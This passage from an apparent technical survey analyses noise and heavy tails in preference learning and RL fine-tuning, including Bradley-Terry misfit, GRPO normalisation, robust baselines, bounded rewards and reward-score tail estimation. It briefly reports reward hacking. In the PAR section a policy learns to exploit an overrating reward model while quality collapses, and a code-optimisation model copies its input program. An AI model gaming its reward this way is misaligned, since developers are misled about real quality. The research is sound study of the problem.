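Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not the annotators' noise is logistic. If the noise is symmetric, a majority still prefers the better response in every pair. Wills and colleagues show that minimising the logistic loss recovers the majority's choice if the model can set the margin of each pair freely. Reward models and DPO can't set margins freely, because they calculate every margin from the scores of individual responses.

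Suppose three responses A, B and C have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, again with Cauchy noise of scale 1. By the table above, the log-odds are 2.70 for A over B, 2.70 for B over C and 3.42 for A over C. Scores that match the first two values put A ahead of C by 5.40 instead of 3.42, so no set of scores matches all three. No set of scores could match the circular pooled preferences in the first section either, but here everyone agrees on the underlying order, and the shape of the noise alone causes the mismatch. Wills and colleagues measure such mismatches by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses, and they prove that a larger model cannot remove them.

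The fit then depends on which pairs the dataset contains. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted margins are 2.37, 2.37 and 4.73. The model then predicts that annotators will choose A over C 99.1% of the time, but the true figure is 96.8%. If the dataset almost never compares A with C, the prediction rises to 99.6%, which understates the flip rate by a factor of about seven.

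The fitted scores in this example keep the right order, which is enough for a developer who only needs a ranking. The gaps between scores matter more when the developer uses them to train a language model. Suppose an unclear medical answer is 5 units worse than a good one, and an answer with a fatal dosage is 100 units worse. If annotators compare each bad answer only with the good one, the fitted gaps are 2.7 and 5.7. The second error is 20 times as bad as the first, but the reward model would treat it as about twice as bad. When the true gap is large, the fitted gap grows only with its logarithm.

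Kallus warns that assuming the wrong curve relating utility gaps to choice probabilities can bias the rewards and misalign the resulting policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) similarly notes that the loss in performance "could be non-negligible". The logarithm changes the relative sizes of the rewards, whereas multiplying them all by the same number would be harmless if the developer fixed how far the model may drift.

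Kallus addresses this by leaving the curve unspecified. One of his methods fits the curve along with the language model and requires only that a larger gap never lowers the probability of choosing the better response. The Cauchy curve meets this requirement. He proves that the method finds the best policy as the amount of data grows, if the model can represent that policy and the comparisons cover enough different gaps. His experiments, on synthetic data and on UltraFeedback with a Qwen3 model, are proofs of concept. The approach assumes the same curve applies to every prompt.

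### Noise that differs between prompts

That last assumption is doubtful, since annotators find some prompts much harder to judge than others. These differences alone can produce heavy tails. In the first section, normal errors whose precision varied between ratings gave a Student-t distribution. Comparisons can show a similar effect. Suppose the true gap is always 5 and the noise is always logistic, but its scale is 1 for 90% of prompts and 10 for the other 10%. Annotators then flip 0.7% of the labels on the first group and 38% on the second. The overall rate is 4.4%, which is closer to the Cauchy figure of 6.3% than to the 0.7% for a single logistic scale.

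If a developer knew the scale for each prompt, they could divide the gap by it. The choice probability would then be σ(gap/scale), and the right margin for the hard prompts in this example would be 0.5 instead of 5. But binary choices reveal only this ratio. Khorasani and colleagues explain that a gap of 5 with a scale of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 with a scale of 2.

They therefore draw on a second kind of feedback, the annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the chosen response. In the version of their method that they develop furthest, the argument of σ in the DPO loss becomes

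(DPO margin − required lead)/scale,

where the required lead increases with the strength rating. With only one comparison for most prompts, they can't estimate a separate scale for each. Instead, they train five preliminary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compute the margins on the prompts that each model has not seen. A small network then learns to predict the scale from features of the prompt.

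The method restricts the scale to between ½ and 2, so the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference is at most twice DPO's limit. This restriction also prevents the method from representing the tenfold difference in the example above.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-normalised form of the method beat comparable DPO models in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on a larger one, as judged by a reward model. This form combines the learned scale with strength ratings and a correction for response length, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling noise. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may reflect uncertain annotations, difficult tasks, unclear prompts or other errors in the preliminary models.

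## What does one extreme reward do in policy-gradient training?

A comparison limits a single error, but that limit doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which trains on the reward model's numeric scores. Whether an extreme score dominates the update depends on how the algorithm converts scores into advantages.

Policy-gradient training adjusts the model so that its responses earn a higher average reward. For a prompt x, the gradient of that average is

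average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x), over the responses y that the model writes.

The second factor is the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero, and subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline is meant to reduce the gradient's variance, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes.

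Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. RLOO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains that this removes the need to train a critic.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a prompt, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.5, so with the mean as baseline, the best response has an advantage of 0.3 and the worst has −0.3. If the reward model mistakenly scores the last response 100, the mean rises to 12.9. The last response now has an advantage of 87, about 290 times what the best response had before. The other seven have advantages between −12.7 and −12.1, so training pushes the model away from its best response almost as hard as from its worst. The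 last response's advantage and the drop in the others' advantages both grow in proportion to the error.

### GRPO's response to an outlier

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also divides by the spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

The constant prevents division by zero. It is 0.0001 in the code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and we ignore it below.

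Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, worked out what this formula does to an outlier. Suppose one reward in a group of G rises by a very large amount Δ. The mean rises by Δ/G. That leaves the outlier about Δ(G − 1)/G above the mean and every other response about Δ/G below it. The standard deviation is then about

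√( [(G−1)²/G² + (G−1)/G²] · Δ²/G ) = Δ · √(G−1)/G.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the outlier an advantage of √(G−1) and every other response an advantage of −1/√(G−1), however large Δ becomes. The gap in advantage between two clean responses (those with correct rewards) is their difference in reward divided by the standard deviation, so it shrinks to zero as Δ grows.

For the group of eight above, the change looks like this:

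| Last reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the last response | Best clean response | Worst clean response | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.60 | −1.60 | 3.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 2.30 | 0.46 | −1.12 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.63 | −0.18 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 32.9 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

A reward of 5 is enough to make the best clean response's advantage negative and shrink the gap by seven-eighths. An extremely low reward has the opposite effect. If the last response gets a reward of −100, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven each get about +0.38, so training reinforces those seven whether they are good or bad.

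GRPO thus limits the size of the damage but loses the information in the affected group, as if the rewards were pass or fail and only the last response had passed. *TRiMS* (2026) notes that the squared advantages in a pass-fail group always sum to G, the group size. The same is true of any group whose rewards differ, so an outlier cannot give its group more weight than other groups in the batch. Within its group of eight, the outlier accounts for seven of the eight units of squared advantage.

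Averaging raw scores does not reduce Cauchy noise. GRPO's advantages, however, never exceed √(G−1) in size, so their averages over many groups converge. If the errors in a group are independent and come from the same distribution, a better response also has a higher advantage on average than a worse one. Training can therefore still improve the policy using such scores, though each group with an extreme error contributes little.

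Persistent reward error is different because the same mistake recurs. If the reward model greatly overrates one type of response, GRPO reinforces that type whenever it appears. When k of the G responses share the same huge score, each gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k). This advantage is still 1 when half the group has that score, and it reaches zero only when the whole group does.

### Why a median baseline is not enough

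The mean is sensitive to extreme rewards, so the median is an obvious replacement for it as the baseline. In the example with a reward of 100, the median is 0.55, so the best clean response again lies above the baseline and the worst below it. Li and colleagues prove that this fixes only part of the problem, because the formula must still divide by a scale term.

No choice of divisor both preserves the contrast between clean responses and limits the outlier's advantage. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the clean responses lose their contrast as before. For example, dividing by the root-mean-square distance from the median gives the best and worst clean responses advantages of 0.007 and −0.010. The signs are right, but the gap is still only 0.02. If the divisor doesn't grow with the outlier, the outlier's advantage has no limit. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median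 distance from the median, is 0.2 here. Dividing by it widens the gap between those clean responses to 3, but gives the mis-scored response an advantage of 497.

Li and colleagues therefore transform each distance u from the baseline before computing the spread:

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²).

The transform leaves small distances almost unchanged and keeps every distance from exceeding κ. With κ = 1 and the median as baseline, the outlier's distance shrinks from 99.45 to 1. Its advantage becomes 2.5, and the clean gap is 1.4 instead of 0.02. Lowering κ to 0.3 raises the gap to 2.3 but also compresses real differences between good responses. The transform comes from a family of robust losses covered in a later section. The original method uses a more elaborate baseline than the median.

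To test the method, they took saved responses from Qwen3-4B-Base and the scores that a learned reward model had given them. They selected 5,000 groups of 16 and shifted one reward in each by up to 16 standard deviations of the whole set of scores. The results at the largest shift were:

| Method | Growth in the divisor | Share of the clean contrast retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO normalisation | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
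| Robust baseline only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust baseline and bounded distances | 1.9 times | 52% |

The robust baseline worked as intended, moving by only 0.06 standard deviations while the mean moved by 1. However, it did not protect the contrast, as the proof predicts. With bounded distances, the share of the contrast retained hardly depended on the size of the error. At a shift of 4 standard deviations, it was 53%, compared with 14.5% for ordinary normalisation.

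The missing half comes from the choice of κ. Rewards within a group typically had a standard deviation of only 0.165, so an outlier capped at 1 was still about six times the normal spread. Shifts of 16 standard deviations are also severe, more than 100 times the spread within a group. These calculations used fixed responses and did not retrain a model, so they confirm how the formulas behave but don't show that a model trained on contaminated rewards would be better.

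In the training experiments, which used ordinary rewards, Li and colleagues compared their full method, RoVR-GSPO, with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages the same way. RoVR-GSPO had higher mean accuracy over three runs in all 20 combinations of model, reward and mathematics benchmark. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points with the learned reward model and 2.1 points with a rule that checked the answers. The rule's rewards are bounded, so protection from extreme scores is unlikely to explain the second gain.

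With the learned reward, changing the advantages alone added only 1.0 point. A separate change to the weights that GSPO gives whole responses added 2.2 points. About 70% of the combined gain came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where it amounts to two or three more correct answers per run. There is therefore only modest evidence that the bounded transform improves training.

### Small groups

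Developers with little computing power often sample only two or four responses per prompt, which makes the mean reward unreliable even without extreme errors. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, measured how often this gives a response an advantage of the wrong sign. Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, treated the sign of each response's advantage relative to the full sample as correct, and then recomputed the sign in random groups of 2, 4 and 8. Wrong signs were most common in groups of 2 and 4, and using the median as the baseline made them less common.

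Kim also deliberately reversed the signs of some advantages while training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversed signs grew, and reversing 5% lowered it by about four percentage points.

His method, MC-GRPO, samples one extra response, subtracts the group's median and divides by the MAD. The median response has an advantage of zero, so he leaves it out of the update, which keeps the number of responses in the update the same. As a control, he sampled the extra response but kept the mean baseline, dropping the response with the smallest advantage. The accuracies on GSM8K were:

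| Responses in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The control suggests the extra response alone does not explain the improvement. The comparison in the first row is less certain, because Kim's main results list four sampled responses for that MC-GRPO run, while his control experiment lists three. Across five model-dataset pairs, the gain with two responses ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 points. With eight responses, the gain was close to zero in two pairs and between 0.6 and 2.6 points in the other three.

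These experiments provide little evidence about extreme rewards, because the GSM8K reward could only be 0, 1.5 or 2. Kim cautions that learned reward models may behave differently. MC-GRPO also divides by the MAD without bounding the distances from the median, so by the argument above an outlier's advantage has no limit. With rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 100, the advantages are −1, 0 and 995. Dividing by the MAD can also be a problem with pass-fail rewards. If two of three responses fail, both the median and the MAD are zero, and only the small constant in the denominator limits the advantage of the one that passed.

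### Larger pools

A larger pool gives a better estimate of the mean, but it also raises the maximum size of a single advantage. The pool can grow without the developer noticing when software treats every step of a long task as a separate member of the group. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found this in agents trained on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Four attempts of up to 50 steps each produced a pool of up to 200 values.

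Wang's software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, so the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for 4 values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of around 5 to 9, which would have been impossible if the software had compared only the four attempts.

Values reached this size without extreme rewards. Each step carried a small bonus for improving the model's prediction of what it would see next, with a weight of 0.1 against a reward of 10 for completing the task. When all four attempts failed, the task reward was the same for every step, and the bonus supplied much of the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then scaled the bonus up to full size. Cutting its weight to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

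In the ALFWorld runs that kept this bonus, the agent ended up predicting almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus. Normalisation that limits large rewards can therefore also give trivial differences as much influence as large ones.

*TRiMS* subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with little variation have little influence. An outlier then harms more groups. Suppose a batch holds 32 groups like the one in the example, and one response in one group is wrongly scored 100. The batch's standard deviation rises from 0.19 to 6.2. In the 31 groups without an error, the gap in advantage between the best and worst responses falls from 3.2 to 0.1. The mis-scored response gets an advantage of 14.

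*Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) caps the advantages after normalising them. This limits the outlier's effect on the update but doesn't restore the contrast between the clean responses, because their advantages have already been divided by the inflated standard deviation. To preserve that contrast, a developer has to limit the extreme reward before computing the standard deviation.

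### Bounded rewards

The simplest way to do that is to bound the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several methods for doing so in PPO. The one they propose, Preference as Reward (PAR), scores a response y against a reference response written by the original model:

new reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The PAR reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that response y would win a comparison with the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most ¼ whatever the reward model's score. Bounding the reward matters especially in PPO because the critic learns by minimizing squared error, so an extreme reward also produces an extreme gradient in the critic. Fu and colleagues observed a much steadier critic loss with PAR.

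They trained Gemma2-2B on prompts from UltraFeedback and had another language model compare the results with the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. The win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark were:

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
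| PAR | 70.8% |

Surprisingly, clipping failed, probably because its limits move. As the model finds responses with higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the upper limit, so even higher scores still increase the reward. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also uses moving limits, but each extra point adds less to the rescaled reward as the range widens. In a separate experiment, a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the problem, and a lower ceiling reduced it more.

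The reward error in these experiments was persistent. The language model learned to write responses that the reward model overrated, so scores rose while quality collapsed. The results therefore support bounding as a way to reduce the reward for such exploitation, but they don't measure protection against random score noise. Fu and colleagues also found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which they take as evidence that much of PAR's advantage comes from stabilising the critic.

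### When the rare high reward is real

If high scores can be correct, bounding the reward shrinks real differences between high-scoring responses. Under PAR, a response 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993 and one 10 points above gets 0.99995, so training barely favors the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation recovers only part of the difference. In a group of three responses 5, 7 and 10 points above the reference, the advantage gap between the top two is 1.46 with raw scores but 0.29 with PAR.

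Suppose the reward is how much faster a program runs, and the developer caps it at a twofold speed-up. A program that runs eight times as fast then gets the same reward as one that runs twice as fast, even though the developer hopes to find such rare, exceptional programs.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) instead gives rare high rewards extra weight. Its method, TailRL, maximises the log probability that a response's reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In practice, each threshold carries one unit of credit, split equally among the responses above it. In the clean group of eight from earlier, seven responses share the credit for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3, but only the best response receives credit for those between 0.7 and 0.8. A gain of 0.1 at the top is therefore worth seven times as much as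 the same gain at the bottom.

In code optimisation, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program. The best of 1,024 programs from a TailRL model ran 7.7 times as fast as the original. In maze navigation, TailRL successfully trained models that initially succeeded only 0.01% of the time, while methods that maximise average reward failed.

These experiments show that the upper tail can hold information that ordinary training wastes. They compare training objectives, so they don't show how much a sigmoid or a cap would have lost. TailRL assumes that the reward is a fixed and correct function of the response. If a high score is an error, its weighting amplifies the error. The assumption is reasonable for a program's speed, which a developer can often check by running the program again, but rerunning a learned reward model would only repeat a persistent error.

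### PPO's heavy-tailed gradients

The most detailed measurements of tails in policy gradients predate the current generation of language models. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on eight simulated robot-control tasks and measured the kurtosis of the gradient lengths. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and occasional extreme values raise it.

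High kurtosis shows that the gradients are far from normal, but not whether their variance is infinite. For a power law with a tail index of 4 or below, the true kurtosis is infinite, but any finite sample gives a finite value. Garg and colleagues also used a tail-index estimator and a normality test, and they discuss the limitations of both.

The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. To find the cause, the team divided each gradient by its advantage. The results were not heavy-tailed, so the advantages caused the heavy tails on fresh data. Most of the extreme advantages were negative, and the researchers suggest that the critic had overestimated how well those actions would turn out. This can happen even if the rewards contain no extreme errors.

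A second source appeared when PPO reused data. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the model is no longer the one that produced the data. To correct for this, it multiplies each gradient by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the action under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Garg and colleagues illustrate the danger with actions drawn from a normal distribution. If the new model's standard deviation s₁ is larger than the old one's s₂, the ratio has a power-law tail with index

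s₁² / (s₁² − s₂²).

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives an index of 5.8. Increasing it by 50% gives an index of 1.8, and the variance of the ratio is then infinite.

PPO clips these ratios to a narrow range around 1, and Garg and colleagues found that this removed much of the heavy-tailedness that came from reusing data. Clipping the ratios does not limit the advantages, however. On the first step after new data arrive, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clipping has no effect and an extreme advantage scales the gradient in full. The clipping is also one-sided, because PPO takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped objectives. A large ratio with a negative advantage therefore keeps its full gradient.

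Garg and colleagues improved performance on five of the eight tasks by clipping the negative advantages directly, but they had to tune the limit separately for each task. When they instead replaced PPO's clipping methods with a robust average of gradients, performance came close to standard PPO on seven tasks but did not beat it. This result supports their view that much of the benefit of clipping comes from controlling heavy tails.

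### Measurements on language models

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that the reward part of each token's gradient in GRPO is the product of a likelihood ratio, an advantage and the gradient of the token's log-probability. Garg and colleagues found that advantages were the source of heavy-tailed gradients on fresh data, but GRPO normalises the advantage, so it cannot become arbitrarily large. The likelihood ratio and the log-probability gradient can still make a few samples dominate.

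Ratios are especially dangerous when they apply to a whole response, because the ratios of its tokens multiply. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the response is about 21,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures the consequences with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 255 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is 1.6, so the average over all 256 is about as noisy as an average over one or two.

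*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tested the effect of clipping by removing it from GRPO on reused data. The gradient's length rose to about 200 times its usual value, and its direction changed by about 51 degrees. Even with clipping, the gradient had almost the same length as the one computed on fresh data but differed from it in direction by about 47 degrees, so controlling the size of an update doesn't guarantee that its direction is right.

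*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) goes further and sets the ratio to 1. This removes the variance that large ratios cause but biases the gradient. In its experiments, the bias did little harm when there were only a few gradient steps per batch.

GSPO reduces the problem by averaging the logarithms of the token ratios, but errors in some of a response's tokens can still shift that average. Li and colleagues tested a robust replacement for the average on saved training records by adding a large error to a fifth of each response's tokens. The replacement reduced the resulting shift by 87%, but the error still changed whether clipping applied in roughly 40% to 48% of responses, about as often as with ordinary averaging.

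The remaining factor depends on how likely each token was. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own output score is one minus its probability, so a token with a 1% probability produces a gradient 99 times as large as one with a 99% probability. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that updates in a GRPO-style method were concentrated on these low-probability tokens. Excluding them from training made the model's reasoning worse, so in this case the tokens with the largest gradients carried useful information.

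These studies show that a small share of responses or tokens can dominate a language model's update, but they attribute this mainly to ratios and token probabilities. No one appears to have measured the kurtosis or tail index of policy gradients for language models yet, as was done for PPO in 2021.

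## Are real rewards and preference labels heavy-tailed?

The reward-model scores plotted so far look mostly light-tailed, at least for ordinary responses. Preference labels and five-point ratings can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because they have a fixed range. Heavy tails are more plausible for vote counts, viewing times and money, which have no fixed range.

### Ratings on a fixed scale

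On a scale from 1 to 5, no error can exceed 4 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained annotators independently scored each response on such a scale. Their scores matched 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more the remaining 17.1%. The average squared difference is therefore between 1.0 (if every larger gap was two points) and 3.0 (if every one was four). If the two annotators' errors are independent and equally variable, each has an error variance between 0.5 and 1.5. With 25 such ratings, the error in their average would have a standard deviation below 0.25.

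Bounded ratings can come from heavy-tailed judgements. Suppose a response deserves a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, the annotator's private judgement has a Cauchy error with scale parameter 0.5, and the annotator picks the nearest rating. About 20% of the ratings would then be 1 or 5, compared with about 4% for a normal error with the same interquartile range. A surplus of extreme ratings is therefore a hint of heavy-tailed latent noise, but annotators who sincerely hold strong and opposite views would produce the same surplus.

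### How to measure a tail

A quantile plot, or Q-Q plot, compares a sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted value against the reference distribution's value at the same rank. The points form a straight line if the two match, and they curve upwards at the right-hand end if the sample has a heavier upper tail. An upward curve against the normal distribution shows only that the tail is heavier than normal. A plot against the exponential distribution tests the boundary between light and heavy tails, but its far end has only a few points, so a single outlier can bend it.

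The Hill estimator, which dates from 1975, puts a number on the tail. Sort the values from largest to smallest, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, and choose how many extremes k to use. Then

h = (1/k) · [log(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + … + log(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)], and the estimated tail index is 1/h.

This works because, if the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/xᵃ above some threshold u, then log(x/u) for values above u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, which h estimates. For example, if the five largest values are 100, 50, 40, 25 and 20 and the sixth is 10, h is 1.38 and the estimated index is 0.72. The standard error is roughly the index divided by √k, or 0.32 here, so these values could easily come from a distribution with a finite mean or from one without.

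If k is too small, the estimate uses too few extremes and is noisy, and if k is too large, it includes ordinary values that don't follow the power law. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) set k to about √n for n values and warn that the estimate can be very noisy when n is below 50. The estimator also returns a finite index for distributions that have no power-law tail. The table shows what it would give for very large samples.

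| Distribution | Largest 10% of values | Largest 1% | Largest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of exceeding t is exp(−√t) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 7.7 | 12 |

For a true power law, the estimate levels off as the researcher looks further into the tail, but for the other two distributions it keeps rising. The distribution in the third row has finite moments of every order, yet its largest 10% of values suggest an infinite variance, and its largest 1% are almost indistinguishable from the Student-t's. The two separate only in the last column, which uses just ten values from a sample of 10,000 and so has a standard error of about 30%.

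Even with an exact power law, distinguishing an index just below 2 from one just above it takes a lot of data. Estimating an index of 2 to within 0.2 (two standard errors) requires about 400 extreme values. If those are the top 1%, the sample must contain about 40,000 values.

Another problem is that reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to every value in the example above raises the estimated index from 0.72 to 3.7. The effect of such a shift becomes negligible far enough out in a true power-law tail, but a researcher has to choose a centre before taking logarithms, and the estimate can depend on that choice.

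Another approach is to measure how the largest value grows with sample size. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, review the three limiting patterns that extreme-value theory allows, which correspond to bounded distributions, light tails such as the normal, and power laws. When the sample grows from 1,000 draws to a million, the typical maximum of a normal distribution rises from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations, while that of a power law with index 2 grows about 32-fold. The exp(−√t) tail is heavy in the broad sense but belongs to the same class as the normal, so this method, too, detects power laws rather than heavy tails in general.

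### Scores from reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied quantile plots and the Hill estimator to two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B.

| Reward model | Text scored | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | ambiguous |
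| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat | approximately normal, with a longer lower tail |

In the ambiguous case, the scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill plot stayed around 0.20 for the highest values. Kwa and colleagues don't say whether this number is h or the index. If it is h, the index would be 5 and the variance finite. They gave more weight to the text from Llama because a language model starts training with outputs more like that text than random tokens. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores and found none extreme enough to change their conclusion that the scores looked light-tailed.

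Later studies of other reward models also mostly found light upper tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 completions of each of several partial answers. The body of the distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. In their work on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. They had to create heavy tails for their experiments by raising the scores to powers as high as 10.

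However, *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark of reward models, noted that the scores of ordinary reward models were usually not close to a standard normal distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the scores for individual prompts had two peaks, each roughly normal, and suggested that training on comparisons pushes responses into a preferred and a non-preferred cluster. A mixture of two normal distributions is light-tailed, but it can look heavy-tailed in a sample if one component is rare and much wider than the other.

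Several of the departures are on the low side. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 scored responses to each of four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. *BEACON* (2025) describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal overall, with occasional low outliers. As the previous section showed, a single extremely low reward can make GRPO reinforce every other response in the group. But moderate skewness isn't evidence of a power law, and neither paper estimates a tail index for the low scores.

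Hsu and colleagues computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found everything from light to heavy tails. Their result doesn't conflict with the others, because they use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many responses score near the maximum. They scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and their version of the estimator measures how close the top scores come to 1. It is the ordinary Hill estimator applied to 1/(1 − r), which turns a reward of 0.9 into 10 and a reward of 0.99 into 100. They also caution that several clusters of scores can mislead the estimator, which is a concern given the two peaks in *Sample, Don't Search*.

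### Light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed errors

The tail of the error matters for training, but researchers can usually observe only the score. Since the score is true utility plus error, a light-tailed score suggests that both parts are light-tailed, but doesn't prove it, because two heavy-tailed parts can cancel each other out. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unusual.

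It may be less unusual than they suppose. In the earlier medical example with Cauchy latent noise, true gaps of 5 and 100 units became fitted reward gaps of 2.7 and 5.7, so the errors are about 2.3 and 94. If the true harm of bad answers followed a power law, this logarithmic compression would give the scores an exponential tail while the errors kept the power law, and a plot of the scores would not reveal the heavy-tailed errors. These particular errors make a disastrous answer look merely poor, so they would reduce the penalty for it without making it attractive.

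Samples from the original model also provide little evidence about responses it almost never writes. A type of response that occurs once in a million samples would probably not appear among 16,000, but reinforcement learning can make it common if it scores highly. Zhang and colleagues observed heavier upper tails when they trained a model to exploit a reward model.

Nor do light tails make errors harmless. Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-n selection, in which a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the larger spread, selection first improves and then gets worse. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

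n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 responses if the means differ by 1 and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2. Yano and colleagues report that their experiments on synthetic data and real reward-model scores were consistent with this theory.

### How often annotators disagree

Studies of preference labels measure disagreement among annotators, which is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15%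 in HelpSteer2.

More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most were not mistakes. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Calling all disagreement "noise" would therefore be misleading, because collecting more labels from the same people would not make it disappear.

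Individual annotators are inconsistent too. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In the PluriHarms dataset, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts were not identical.

Other researchers use a model to find suspicious labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human comparisons and found that it disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Reversing those labels improved DPO results on both datasets, which suggests that this corrected more labels than it spoiled. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses a different method and flags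 39% of HH-RLHF but only 3.6% of HelpSteer. The two figures for HH-RLHF show that such estimates depend strongly on the method.

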